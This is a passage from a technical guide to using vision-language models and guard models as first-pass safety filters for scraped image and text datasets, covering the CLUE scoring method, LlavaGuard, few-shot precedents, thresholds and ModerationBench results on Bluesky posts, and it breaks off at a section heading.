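For each precondition, CLUE asks the VLM a yes-or-no question. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. CLUE reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and calculates:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other words, which the formula excludes. The model generates only one token, so this is much faster than generating a written explanation.

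Wang and colleagues found that counting a precondition as met when the score is above 0.5 fails, because the wording of a question can push the answer towards "No" whatever the picture shows. For the question about imminent death, InternVL2-76B, a large open VLM from 2024, scored below 0.5 on many images that did show such injuries.

CLUE therefore asks the same question without the image and subtracts the result:

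corrected score = score with the image − score without the image

The corrected score is the original score minus *b*, the score without the image. CLUE counts the precondition as met if the corrected score is above 0.8 × (1 − *b*), and as not met if it is below −0.3 × *b*. This means the original score must be above 0.8 + 0.2*b* to count as met and below 0.7*b* to count as not met.

A quick "yes" therefore always needs a score above 0.8. The subtraction affects rejections more. If *b* is 0.10, a simple cut-off at 0.5 would reject a precondition that scored 0.40, but CLUE rejects only scores below 0.07 and examines those between 0.07 and 0.82 more closely.

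For these unclear cases, CLUE checks for errors caused by the background. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a VLM wrongly answered that an animal's throat was slit, apparently because of blood on the ground and on its legs. CLUE uses an object detector to find the main object in the question, removes it from the picture and runs the question through the VLM again. If the score falls by more than 0.6, CLUE counts the precondition as met, because the answer depended on the object.

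If the case is still unclear, the VLM reasons in writing about the precondition, then summarises its answer and reason in JSON. CLUE saves this step for last because it is slower.

### An example with a harmless rule

Suppose a team wants to remove pictures of "badly behaved cats". A checkable rule would be "The image must not show a cat on a table that has food on it." For one photograph, the CLIP similarity between image and rule is 0.27, which is above the threshold of 0.22, so CLUE continues. The rule has three preconditions. The numbers below are invented.

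| Precondition | Score with image | Score without image (*b*) | Not met below | Met above | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A cat is visible | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Met |
| The cat is on a table | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.82 | Unclear |
| There is food on the table | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.92 | Met |

For the second precondition, CLUE removes the cat from the picture and scores the precondition again. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.15, a drop of only 0.25, so the case remains unclear. The VLM's written reasoning then identifies the white surface under the cat as a tablecloth, and the VLM answers yes. All three preconditions are now met, so CLUE flags the photograph. A cut-off at 0.5 would not have flagged it because of the second row.

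### How well CLUE works

Wang and colleagues report that CLUE with InternVL2-76B reached 95.9 percent recall, 94.8 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.949. When the same model received all 14 rules in one prompt and answered yes or no, recall was 79.7 percent and F1 was 0.846. Asking it to think step by step about the whole policy lowered recall to 75.3 percent. Smaller models gained more from CLUE. Recall for Qwen2-VL-7B, the model that screened Qilin's images, rose from 36.7 to 88.9 percent.

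The researchers also removed steps one at a time to measure their effect:

| Step removed | VLM | Without the step | Full CLUE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Corrected probability scores | InternVL2-8B | 66.6% accuracy | 87.4% accuracy |
| Preconditions | InternVL2-8B | 82.7% accuracy | 87.4% accuracy |
| Preconditions | LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 82.2% accuracy | 86.2% accuracy |
| Comparison with the main object removed | InternVL2-8B | 90.5% recall | 91.2% recall |

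The corrected scores matter most. Comparing the image with and without its main object adds little recall, though it reduces slow reasoning steps from 1.32 to 1.16 per image. A team short of time could probably leave this comparison out.

The test set is very different from a raw scrape. An image generator made all of the images, about 700 that break a rule and 700 that come close, and none has a caption. The generator's prompts came from the same rules that CLUE then checked, and the researchers discarded poor images and those that did not match their prompts. Real posts are messier, and many are unsafe in ways that no written rule covers.

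The reported figures imply that CLUE flagged about 6 percent of the safe images. At that rate, in a scrape where 3 percent of images are unsafe, only about a third of the flagged images would be unsafe. The actual share might be higher, because most safe images are nowhere near breaking a rule.

CLUE is also slow. InternVL2-8B took 22 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and InternVL2-76B took 102 seconds on four. At the faster rate, four million images would take one processor 2.8 years, longer than the single reviewer in the first section would need. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE to label images for training a smaller, faster model instead. A dataset team could also reserve it for posts that a faster filter classifies with low confidence.

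### LlavaGuard and other models trained to read a policy

Unlike CLUE, LlavaGuard relies on training. It fine-tunes two VLMs, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to read an image and a policy and return a safety rating, a category and a reason. The smaller one takes 0.075 seconds per image on an A100, so it could screen four million images in about three and a half days.

The training images for *LlavaGuard* came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, where most of the unsafe images show violence or hate. The team added images from Google and Bing until each category had at least 100. People labelled every image with a category and one of four severity levels, which the team reduced to "safe" and "unsafe" for the model's rating. The finished dataset has 5,466 samples, of which 4,571 were for training and 824 for testing.

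To teach the models to follow the policy, the team added copies of unsafe images with changed prompts. In some copies, the prompt allowed the category that the image violated, and the correct rating became "safe". A model that ignored the policy would get these wrong. In other copies, the prompt allowed up to three unrelated categories, and the rating stayed "unsafe". These changes only relax the policy, so the models were not comparably trained on rules that newly forbid something.

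A VLM wrote the explanations in LlavaGuard's training data after receiving the correct rating and category. LlavaGuard therefore learned to write explanations that fit a verdict, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

On its own test set, the results were:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 88.0% |
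| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 72.9% | 56.0% | 81.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, before fine-tuning | 60.8% | 29.2% | 75.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe images that the model passes. The comparison favours LlavaGuard, because the same team collected and labelled the training and test images under the same default policy. In a separate check on images from five other collections, people agreed with 88 percent of LlavaGuard's ratings and 81 percent of its reasons.

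The reported scores also imply that the 7B model gave the correct answer on about 89 percent of the test prompts that allowed a previously forbidden category. This figure needs to be read alongside recall, because a model can score well on these prompts by flagging very little. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, got essentially all of them right this way, with a recall of 0.56 percent.

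*LlavaGuard* is designed to assess content under any policy the user provides, but two other tests give reason for caution. On CLUE's test images, a 34-billion-parameter version had a recall of 26.1 percent, and changing its prompt did not help. This is partly because LlavaGuard's default rules, unlike CLUE's, do not forbid baths or two people on a bed. In the other test, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, used LlavaGuard's method to fine-tune a model on ten categories, then adapted it to an eleventh with only 16 images. On the new category, precision was 78 percent but recall was 36 percent, so the model flagged few safe images but missed most unsafe ones, which makes it poorly suited to first-pass filtering.

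LlavaGuard rates images, so the team with the humour dataset would need a separate filter for captions. Its policy has a hate category but no assessment of bias, which *LlavaGuard* leaves to future work.

Later guard models are designed to follow policies more closely. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents SafeGuard-VL, which is trained first to understand unsafe content and then to apply policies. It outperformed earlier fine-tuned guards on the paper's own benchmark, but a 7B version had a Policy Shift Score of only 4.0 when Song and colleagues tested it.

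Song and colleagues trained a guard model on pairs of prompts that show the same image under two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it. The training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is clearly higher under the policy that forbids the image. The 7B model reached a Policy Shift Score of 72.1. It also beat SafeGuard-VL on the other paper's benchmark, with an F1 of 0.62 against 0.46, so the improvement extends beyond the test it was built for. Its F1 was lower on unfamiliar policies (0.67) than on policies similar to those in training (0.87).

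Written reasoning did not help this guard model. The version that gave short answers had an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.65 for the one trained to reason first. Reasoning did raise the Policy Shift Score of Qwen3.5-35B, a general VLM without this training, from 18.6 to 29.8. But each verdict then took 13 seconds instead of about a tenth of a second, which is a strong reason to use reasoning only for unclear posts.

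*SingGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.91 across six image tests for its 4B guard model, but no model in the comparison scored above 0.87 on hateful memes. A good average can therefore hide weaker results on the material a humour dataset is most likely to contain.

### Adding past decisions as examples

When a rule is easier to demonstrate than to define, a team can put a few correctly labeled posts in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. Bonagiri and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on the titles and thumbnails of 3,000 YouTube videos. The model was right 70 percent of the time without examples, 79 percent with eight and 80 percent with fourteen. Most of the gain came from the first eight, so a longer list may not justify the extra computation.

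For each video, a program searched a labelled collection for titles that shared important features with the new one, and placed the most similar example last in the prompt. With fourteen examples, titles alone gave 78.1 percent accuracy, and adding machine-written captions in place of the thumbnails lowered it to 73.7 percent.

These results call for some caution because the reference label was the majority view of crowdworkers, a domain expert and a language model, and so may favour models that make similar judgements. The harm categories also included clickbait and "addictive" content such as game play, which most safety filters would ignore. On a separate collection of hate speech, eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 77 to 94 percent but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which was already 92 percent. The paper gives conflicting figures for a third collection, with examples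 lowering GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about two points in one table and raising it by 17 in another.

Yang and colleagues add an explanation to each example and call the result a precedent. A precedent contains an image, a caption, the policy, the correct label and the explanation. To create one, a VLM describes a labelled image, judges it and explains its verdict. If the verdict matches the human label, the program stores the precedent. Otherwise, it tells the VLM that its analysis was wrong and prompts it to criticise and rewrite the caption before judging the image again. This second attempt increased the share of labelled images that produced a usable precedent from 75 to 90 percent.

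On the second attempt, telling the model it was wrong gives away the answer because the question is yes-or-no. Some of the recovered precedents may therefore contain a better description, while others may only justify the opposite verdict. A team could read a sample before using them.

When a new image arrives, the program uses CLIP to find the most similar stored image, and adds that precedent's policy and reason to the prompt. With 16 labelled images for each of 11 policies, adding precedents raised GPT-4o's F1 to 0.726, from 0.584 when it received the definitions of all 11 policies and no precedents.

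Part of this gain probably comes from reducing the number of policies the model has to consider. When GPT-4o had to check only one known policy, its F1 was already 0.712 without precedents. Finding a similar case helps identify which policy is likely to be relevant, much as CLUE's relevance check does.

The gain also varied by category. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.74 for health content and from 0.29 to 0.66 for spam. The policies for these two categories forbid material that few people would call unsafe, including images about vaccination. F1 rose only from 0.475 to 0.510 for hate and fell slightly for sexual content. Precedents seem most useful for unusual local rules and less useful for the four harms in the sample prompt.

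Poorly chosen examples can make a filter worse. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, had an F1 of 0.55 with policy definitions alone, 0.61 with relevant examples and 0.34 with random ones. A team without a good way to find similar cases may do better with written rules. On real Bluesky posts, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found almost no difference between detailed rules and past decisions for Gemini 3.5 (F1 0.60 and 0.59), although using past decisions cost nearly three times as much.

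### When a yes-or-no answer is enough

A yes-or-no answer is enough if the team has already decided how to treat every flagged post and can accept the resulting errors. For example, if a small project flags 300 posts and someone checks them all, a score would only change the order of review.

A larger project usually needs a score, because it has to choose between missing unsafe posts and flagging too many harmless ones. Suppose the humour team can review 300,000 posts. It runs a scoring filter on a labelled random sample and estimates what would happen at three thresholds across all four million posts, of which 120,000 are unsafe. These figures are invented:

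| Flag posts scoring above | Posts flagged | Unsafe posts found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 600,000 | 110,400 | 92% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 240,000 | 96,000 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 80,000 | 66,000 | 55% | 83% |

A threshold of 0.5 leaves some reviewing time unused, so the team could lower it a little and find more unsafe posts. If the team later hires more reviewers, it can lower the threshold again without rerunning the model. With a yes-or-no filter, it would have to reword the prompt and screen all four million posts again.

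CLUE's probability formula can supply such a score, but only if the team can get the model's token probabilities. Anyone running an open model has them, but some commercial services don't provide them. The verdict should also come first in the reply, because after a paragraph of reasoning the model has usually settled on an answer and the scores bunch near 0 and 1.

Without token probabilities, a team can ask the model to write a number, as *Spook the Machine* does on a scale from 0 to 100. That number is generated text, so the team has to check that posts with higher scores really are unsafe more often. A set of labels is simpler. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) trains a guard model to choose among five safety labels instead of two. If the labels run from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, the team can set its threshold between any two of them.

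None of these scores is automatically the probability that a post is unsafe. A score of 0.7 might mean that 70 percent of such posts are unsafe, or only 20 percent. The same score can also mean different things for different categories, since CLUE's scores without an image show that a model may lean towards "No" on one question and "Yes" on another. The team should therefore choose a separate threshold for each harm, using posts labelled by people, and recheck the thresholds after any change to the model or the prompt.

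## How often is the first pass wrong on real posts?

In a test on random posts from the social network Bluesky, the vision-language model with the highest F1 score missed about a third of the unsafe posts, and nearly half of the posts it flagged were safe. The result comes from ModerationBench, a benchmark that *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* introduced in September 2026. ModerationBench includes an unselected sample of ordinary posts, with whatever text and images they contained, so it is a better guide to how a filter would do on a raw scrape than most image-safety benchmarks, which consist of pictures that somebody searched for.

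### Four sets of Bluesky posts

ModerationBench contains 4,000 posts in four sets of 1,000:

- *Random posts* come from Bluesky's public stream, with an equal number from each month between March and December 2025.
- *Moderated posts* already carried a label from Bluesky's own moderation service. The set is balanced across nine kinds of harm.
- *Near-moderated posts* had no such label, but an embedding search found them to be the closest matches to the moderated ones.
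- *Safe posts* come from verified accounts of news media, universities, governments, charities and science organisations.

Two of the researchers independently labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.813, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A post counted as unsafe if it needed one of Bluesky's warning labels. These cover non-sexual nudity and rudeness as well as pornography, threats and gore, so someone building a humour dataset might want to keep some posts that ModerationBench counts as unsafe.

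The annotators judged unsafe 2.7 percent of the random posts, 83.7 percent of the moderated posts, 34.6 percent of the near-moderated posts and none of the safe posts. Only the first figure estimates how common unsafe posts are on Bluesky. The near-moderated posts came from a search for likely misses, so the 34.6 percent shows that harmful posts get past Bluesky's service but not how many.

Rare unsafe posts are also harder to label than the overall kappa suggests. On the random set, the two annotators at first disagreed about 31 posts, more than the 27 finally judged unsafe. They settled 21 by discussion and left 10 to the third annotator, so some of the reference labels may have been close calls.

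The annotators also saw each post without the conversation around it. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, labelled posts in the same way to audit Bluesky's service. Their annotators agreed with the service on 90.9 percent of the standalone posts it had labelled but only 71.5 percent of the replies. A scraper that saves replies without their threads creates the same problem for the filter and for anyone who checks its output.

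### Results on random posts

Each model received the full Bluesky policy and assigned each post one label or none. The table shows the results for the two strongest open models, two commercial models and Bluesky's own service.

| Filter | Posts flagged | Unsafe posts found, of 24 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29 | 16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 34 | 15 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
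| Gemma 4 31B | 38 | 16 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The published scores fit a set of 988 posts with 24 unsafe better than the full 1,000 with 27 unsafe, so a few posts were probably missing from the test. The counts in the table are calculated from the scores on that assumption.

The recall figures are rough because there are so few unsafe posts. Gemini found 16 of 24, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.82. With the same recall on all 27 unsafe posts, the interval would be 0.48 to 0.81. Gemini may therefore miss between a fifth and half of the unsafe posts on Bluesky. The difference in recall between Gemini and GPT-5.6 is only two posts and could easily be due to chance. The difference in false alarms is larger, with 13 for Gemini and 31 for GPT-5.6.

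In the sample audited by Singh and colleagues, Bluesky's service made no false alarms but missed 21 of 27 unsafe posts. It sends images to Hive, a commercial classifier, and fixed rules convert Hive's scores into labels for sexual, graphic and self-harm content. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, mostly to posts that users have reported. The service found 6 of the 10 unsafe posts of the kinds it labels automatically and none of the 17 others.

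That gives a recall of 0.22, compared with 0.12 in ModerationBench. Both papers report 27 unsafe random posts, 6 of them labelled by Bluesky, so they probably used the same sample. If three of the posts that dropped out were unsafe and labelled by Bluesky, recall would fall from 6 of 27 to 3 of 24, or 0.125.

Singh and colleagues also examined what the automated step misses. They ran 336 unlabelled posts, all closely resembling labelled ones, through Hive and a public copy of Bluesky's rules, which flagged 47. Two annotators judged 36 of the other 289 unsafe. Hive had given 22 of these a fairly high score in a relevant category, but below the fixed threshold. The remaining 14 had high scores in categories that the rules ignored, such as cleavage.

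Lower thresholds would catch some of the 22, and a dataset builder can tolerate more false alarms than a platform that hides labelled posts from its users. A conventional classifier in a dataset pipeline could therefore have higher recall than Bluesky's.

### Why the same models score 0.92 on moderated posts

On the moderated set, all four VLMs in the table had an F1 of 0.92. Gemini's results on the different sets help explain the gap. The last column is an estimate from the other figures.

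| Set | Unsafe posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of safe posts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | about 1.5% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | about 12% |
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | about two-thirds |

Most of the moderated posts are unsafe, so a filter that flags every post would score well on them, with a precision of 0.837, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91. The same filter would get an F1 of about 0.05 on the random posts. An F1 of 0.92 on the moderated set is therefore barely better than flagging everything, while an F1 of 0.60 on the random set is much better.

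Prevalence doesn't explain the difference in recall, because recall depends only on the unsafe posts. Those in the moderated set are probably easier to recognise, since a classifier or a moderator had already picked them out. The random set also includes unsafe posts that nobody had noticed or reported.

The safe posts in the moderated set are ones that Bluesky labelled and the annotators cleared, such as body art that looks like self-harm. Gemini flagged about two-thirds of these, compared with 1.5 percent of the safe posts in the random set. When given the full policy, none of the four models flagged any posts from the verified organisations. That is reassuring for a team collecting press releases, but it is little evidence of how the models would handle memes.

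### What the errors mean for a million posts

Suppose a team runs Gemini 3.5 on a million posts like those in the random set. At a prevalence of 2.7 percent, 27,000 of them are unsafe. With a recall of 0.67, the filter catches about 18,000 and misses 9,000.

If 55 percent of the filter's flags are correct (its precision), the 18,000 correct flags are part of a total of about 33,000. The other 15,000 are false alarms, which make up 1.5 percent of the 973,000 safe posts.

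If the team removes every flagged post, about 0.9 percent of the remaining posts are unsafe, down from 2.7 percent. A user who browses a few hundred posts will probably still come across an unsafe one.

Now suppose the million posts come from a tamer source, where only 0.27 percent are unsafe, and the filter makes errors at the same rates:

| | 2.7% unsafe | 0.27% unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe posts | 27,000 | 2,700 |
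| Caught | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Missed | 9,000 | 900 |
| False alarms | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Precision | 55% | 11% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost all the posts are safe in both cases, but the number of correct flags falls to a tenth. With the same filter, a reviewer who found one unsafe post in every two flags would now find one in every nine.

The general formula is:

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

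Here *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of safe posts that the filter flags. On a forum where 10 percent of posts were unsafe, a recall of 67 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent would give a precision of 83 percent.

Real error rates would also depend on the source. A tamer source may contain fewer borderline posts and so produce fewer false alarms than the table suggests. A collection of edgy jokes might contain many safe posts that resemble unsafe ones, and Gemini flagged about 12 percent of the safe posts in the near-moderated set.

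The starting figures are also uncertain. Finding 27 unsafe posts in 1,000 is consistent with a prevalence of about 1.9 to 3.9 percent, and the interval for Gemini's precision is about 0.38 to 0.72. A team can use the calculation to decide whether it needs two reviewers or twenty, but not to predict how many unsafe posts will remain.

### How detailed rules change the verdicts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested four versions of the prompt. The shortest, at 242 words, only defined each label. Other versions added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the reasons for moderation, or detailed rules on what each label covers and exempts. The full version was about 3,000 words long.

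Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet draft the detailed rules for sexual and graphic content from Hive's documentation. They also took points from Bluesky's transparency report. One rule exempts crude language aimed at a situation or object instead of a person, so "this printer is a piece of shit" would pass.

The models flagged far more random posts than the human annotators did when given only definitions. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The community guidelines helped less, and for some models, adding them to the detailed rules raised the flagging rate slightly.

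Most verdicts stayed the same whichever version the model received. Gemma 4 gave 95 percent of the random posts the same verdict every time. The other 5 percent is nearly twice the share of posts that are unsafe, and it is enough to change precision a great deal.

Fewer flags can also mean more misses, so a team should compare recall as well as F1 before choosing the longer prompt.

The models may not need all 3,000 words of the policy. After Gemma 4 judged the moderated posts, the researchers prompted it to quote the policy passages that supported each verdict, and it quoted only half of the 177 rules. A quoted rule isn't necessarily the one that produced the verdict, and the researchers didn't test a shorter policy, but the unquoted rules would be sensible ones to try removing.

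Detailed rules can also be read in different ways. Gemma 4 labelled the post "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" a threat, while Qwen3.5 passed it as political opinion. Two of the researchers reviewed disagreements like this one and chose the better verdict, but their agreement with each other was only fair (kappa = 0.27). Some of the models' recorded errors are therefore disputes about the policy, which a team can settle by adding a rule.

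### Labelled examples can raise recall

The researchers also replaced the detailed rules with examples of past decisions. Each prompt contained short label definitions, ten posts for each label that Bluesky had applied, and ten safe posts. The best examples were "prototypical" posts, those closest to the average embedding for their label.

Judged by F1, these examples were about as good as detailed rules. Precision and recall show a more useful difference:

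| Model | Precision with rules | Precision with examples | Recall with rules | Recall with examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

With examples, Gemma 4 found 22 of the 24 unsafe posts, compared with 16 under the rules. It also flagged more of all posts, 7.1 percent instead of about 3.8 percent. A team that planned to review every flag might accept that tradeoff, although F1 was slightly lower with examples. The improvement is only six posts, so it needs checking on a larger sample.

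Some of Gemma's gain may come from the test setup. The examples didn't fit into one prompt for the open models, so each post went through three separate checks, for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and was flagged if any check flagged it. This setup favours recall even without examples, and a team could try it with written rules.

Choosing the examples most similar to each new post made the models flag many more safe posts. Across ten models, the average share of safe random posts flagged was 13.6 percent with prototypical examples, 17.2 percent with randomly chosen examples and 28.7 percent with the most similar examples. Llama 4 flagged 49 percent of all random posts when given the most similar examples. Many of the extra false alarms were for rudeness.

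Yang and colleagues found the opposite in the tests in the previous section, where relevant examples helped and random ones did harm. Their program added one similar case with a written explanation. Here the models received dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had labelled unsafe and only ten safe ones, all without explanations. This mix may have pushed the models towards flagging anything that superficially resembled the unsafe posts.

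### Speed and cost

On a single H200 graphics processor, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and an image per minute when given the full policy. With only the label definitions, it processed 61. At the slower rate, the humour team's four million posts would take one processor about 57 days, or eight processors about a week.

Speed depends more on the choice of model than on the length of the policy. Llama 4 Scout, which doesn't reason before answering, took 0.28 seconds for a post with text and an image, while Gemma 4 took 1.23 seconds. Examples slow processing because they add many images to every request. With prototypical examples, Gemma 4 handled about 10 posts a minute. At that rate, four million posts would take one processor nine months.

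For the commercial models, the bill for all 4,000 benchmark posts scales directly to four million:

| Model and prompt | 4,000 posts | Four million posts at the same rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | $41 | $41,000 |
| Gemini 3.5, prototypical examples | $113 | $113,000 |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | $63 | $63,000 |
| GPT-5.6, prototypical examples | $2,001 | $2 million |

A longer prompt doesn't always cost more. Gemini cost $48 with definitions and detailed rules but $41 with the full policy, because it produced less reasoning before each answer. A trial on a few hundred posts will give a better estimate of the cost than counting the words in the prompt.

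### Guard models against general models

Guard models might seem the obvious choice, but in ModerationBench two recent ones had lower F1 scores on random posts than general models from the same companies:

| Model | Policy in the prompt | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
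| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Meta's Llama Guard 4 did badly on both kinds of error. Under its own policy, it missed more than half of the unsafe random posts and flagged 15 percent of the posts from verified organisations. Meta trained it to check chatbot prompts and replies against a fixed list of harms that differs from Bluesky's, so some errors were to be expected. Supplying Bluesky's policy helped only partly. Llama Guard still passed many targeted insults and nude images that Llama 4 Scout, the general model used for comparison, flagged under the same policy.

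Shieldstral, from the French company Mistral, has the opposite problem. It found 23 of the 24 unsafe posts but flagged a third of all posts. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that answers one yes-or-no question about a post with a score between 0 and 1. To apply Bluesky's policy, the ModerationBench researchers ran it ten times on each post, once per type of harm, and flagged the post if any score exceeded 0.5.

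A safe post checked against ten questions has ten chances to be wrongly flagged. If each question wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe posts, and the errors were independent, the ten together would flag about 34 percent of them (1 − 0.96¹⁰). The real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how a small error rate per question can produce the result in the table.

Shieldstral's training may also contribute. For image safety, Calvi and colleagues instructed the model to apply a strict standard and duplicated unsafe examples because there were fewer of them. Both choices make sense for a model that must not miss harm, but they could make it flag too many posts in a collection where 97 percent are safe.

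A team could raise the threshold above 0.5, which ModerationBench did not test. Because Shieldstral is small, a team could also run it first and send only the posts it flags, a third of the total, to a slower VLM. In this sample, Shieldstral would have let one unsafe post through without a second check.

Some of the gap between Shieldstral and Mistral's general model may be due to size and not to safety training. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* describes the general model as Shieldstral's base, but it appears to be Mistral Small 3.2, which has 24 billion parameters. Calvi and colleagues built Shieldstral on Ministral-3B, which is one-eighth the size.

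Other evidence shows that guard models can do at least as well as general ones. On the policy-shift benchmark described in the previous section, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 0.20, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. But the 7B guard model from Song and colleagues reached 0.77, and people reached 0.90. However, Song and colleagues wrote both the training policies and the test, and they chose borderline images, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary posts.

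Among the general models in the table, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral found 20 and 21 of the 24 unsafe posts, more than Gemini 3.5 did, but they flagged two to three times as many posts. For a team with enough reviewers, either could be a better first pass than the model with the highest F1.

### Conventional classifiers against the first VLMs

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) was the earliest large comparison of this kind, and the models it tested are now outdated. It ran five conventional classifiers and three VLMs on about 10,000 images. The images covered 11 categories from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator, including hate, violence, sexual content, deception and spam.

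GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available VLM, had the best overall F1, at 0.71. Two small open models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, scored 0.56 and 0.55. Researchers at the time often combined Q16, the CLIP-based classifier from the first section, with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and rejected any image that either one flagged. The pair scored 0.67, better than the small models and not far behind GPT-4V, but that score leaves out the types of harm the pair could not cover.

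GPT-4V's result also depended heavily on the prompt. A bare request to classify the image as safe or unsafe gave an F1 of 0.61. Adding definitions raised it to 0.68, and telling the model to forget its own definition of unsafe images raised it to 0.71. According to Qu and colleagues, classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took about 50 minutes, which they concluded was impractical for large datasets. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 cost about $10 and $16 per 1,000 posts in ModerationBench, where the policy was much longer and there was often more to read. The larger change since 2024 is that an open model such as Gemma 4, running on a single processor, now comes close to the commercial ones.

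### Why newer benchmark scores do not carry over

Many newer tests report much better results than ModerationBench does on random posts. *SafeVision* (2025) reports accuracies of 92.0 and 91.3 percent for its guard model on its own two test sets. Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.84 for Shieldstral on three image benchmarks, compared with 0.13 in ModerationBench.

Prevalence explains most of that gap. Shieldstral's results on random posts imply that it flags about 33 percent of safe posts and 96 percent of unsafe ones. In UnsafeBench, one of the three benchmarks, 40 percent of the images are unsafe (4,048 of 10,146). At that prevalence, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.78. A filter can therefore score close to the state of the art on a benchmark and still overwhelm a dataset team with false alarms.

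The measured error rate also depends on how researchers choose test images. *SafeVision* drew its first test set from LAION-400M and kept only images on which four VLMs voted unanimously, as described in the first section. That vote removes the doubtful cases, which a filter is most likely to get wrong. AI models generated 2,213 of the 2,863 images in the second set, a very different mix from a scrape of photographs and memes.

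*SafeVision* reports that its accuracy falls to 71.4 percent on UnsafeBench, a test set made by others. Its lead over GPT-4o, a 2024 model, shrinks from 8.6 percentage points on the first test set to about one. LlavaGuard's 34B version did even worse when *SafeVision* tested it on unfamiliar material, and its accuracy was zero on one collection of weapon images.

UnsafeBench is a harder test, but it isn't a raw scrape either. Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for 158 keywords related to unsafe content, and at least half of the images came from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They also left out 2,786 images that the annotators couldn't classify, such as blurry pictures and unreadable text, though a first-pass filter has to classify those too.

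Benchmarks also differ in what they count as unsafe. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* points out that tests such as UnsafeBench apply one fixed definition of harm. A high score shows that a model's judgments match that definition, so a team with different rules may see quite different errors. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tests the use of rules more directly, with 2,166 cases that combine an image and text. Models could often pick out the evidence relevant to a rule but failed to combine it into a justified decision. For example, a model might detect both a knife and a kitchen but still apply the weapons rule without its exception for cooking.

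Even the labels may be wrong. The three annotators in UnsafeBench reached a Fleiss' kappa, a version of the same agreement measure for more than two people, of only 0.47. Bao, Wang and colleagues (*VMODA*, 2025) found inconsistent or disputed labels in five popular image-safety datasets and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom confirmed them. When two models differ by only a point or two on such a benchmark, annotator errors may determine which one ranks higher.

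## What does the filter miss, and what does it remove by mistake?

A filter's overall error rate averages over harms it usually detects and harms it almost never detects. Gemini 3.5 missed about a third of the unsafe Bluesky posts, but a team can't tell from that figure whether the misses were spread evenly across types of harm or were mostly racist jokes. False alarms can be just as uneven, so a filter that flags only a few percent of safe posts may still remove a much larger share of the safe posts written by, or about, a particular group.

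### Recall for five kinds of harm

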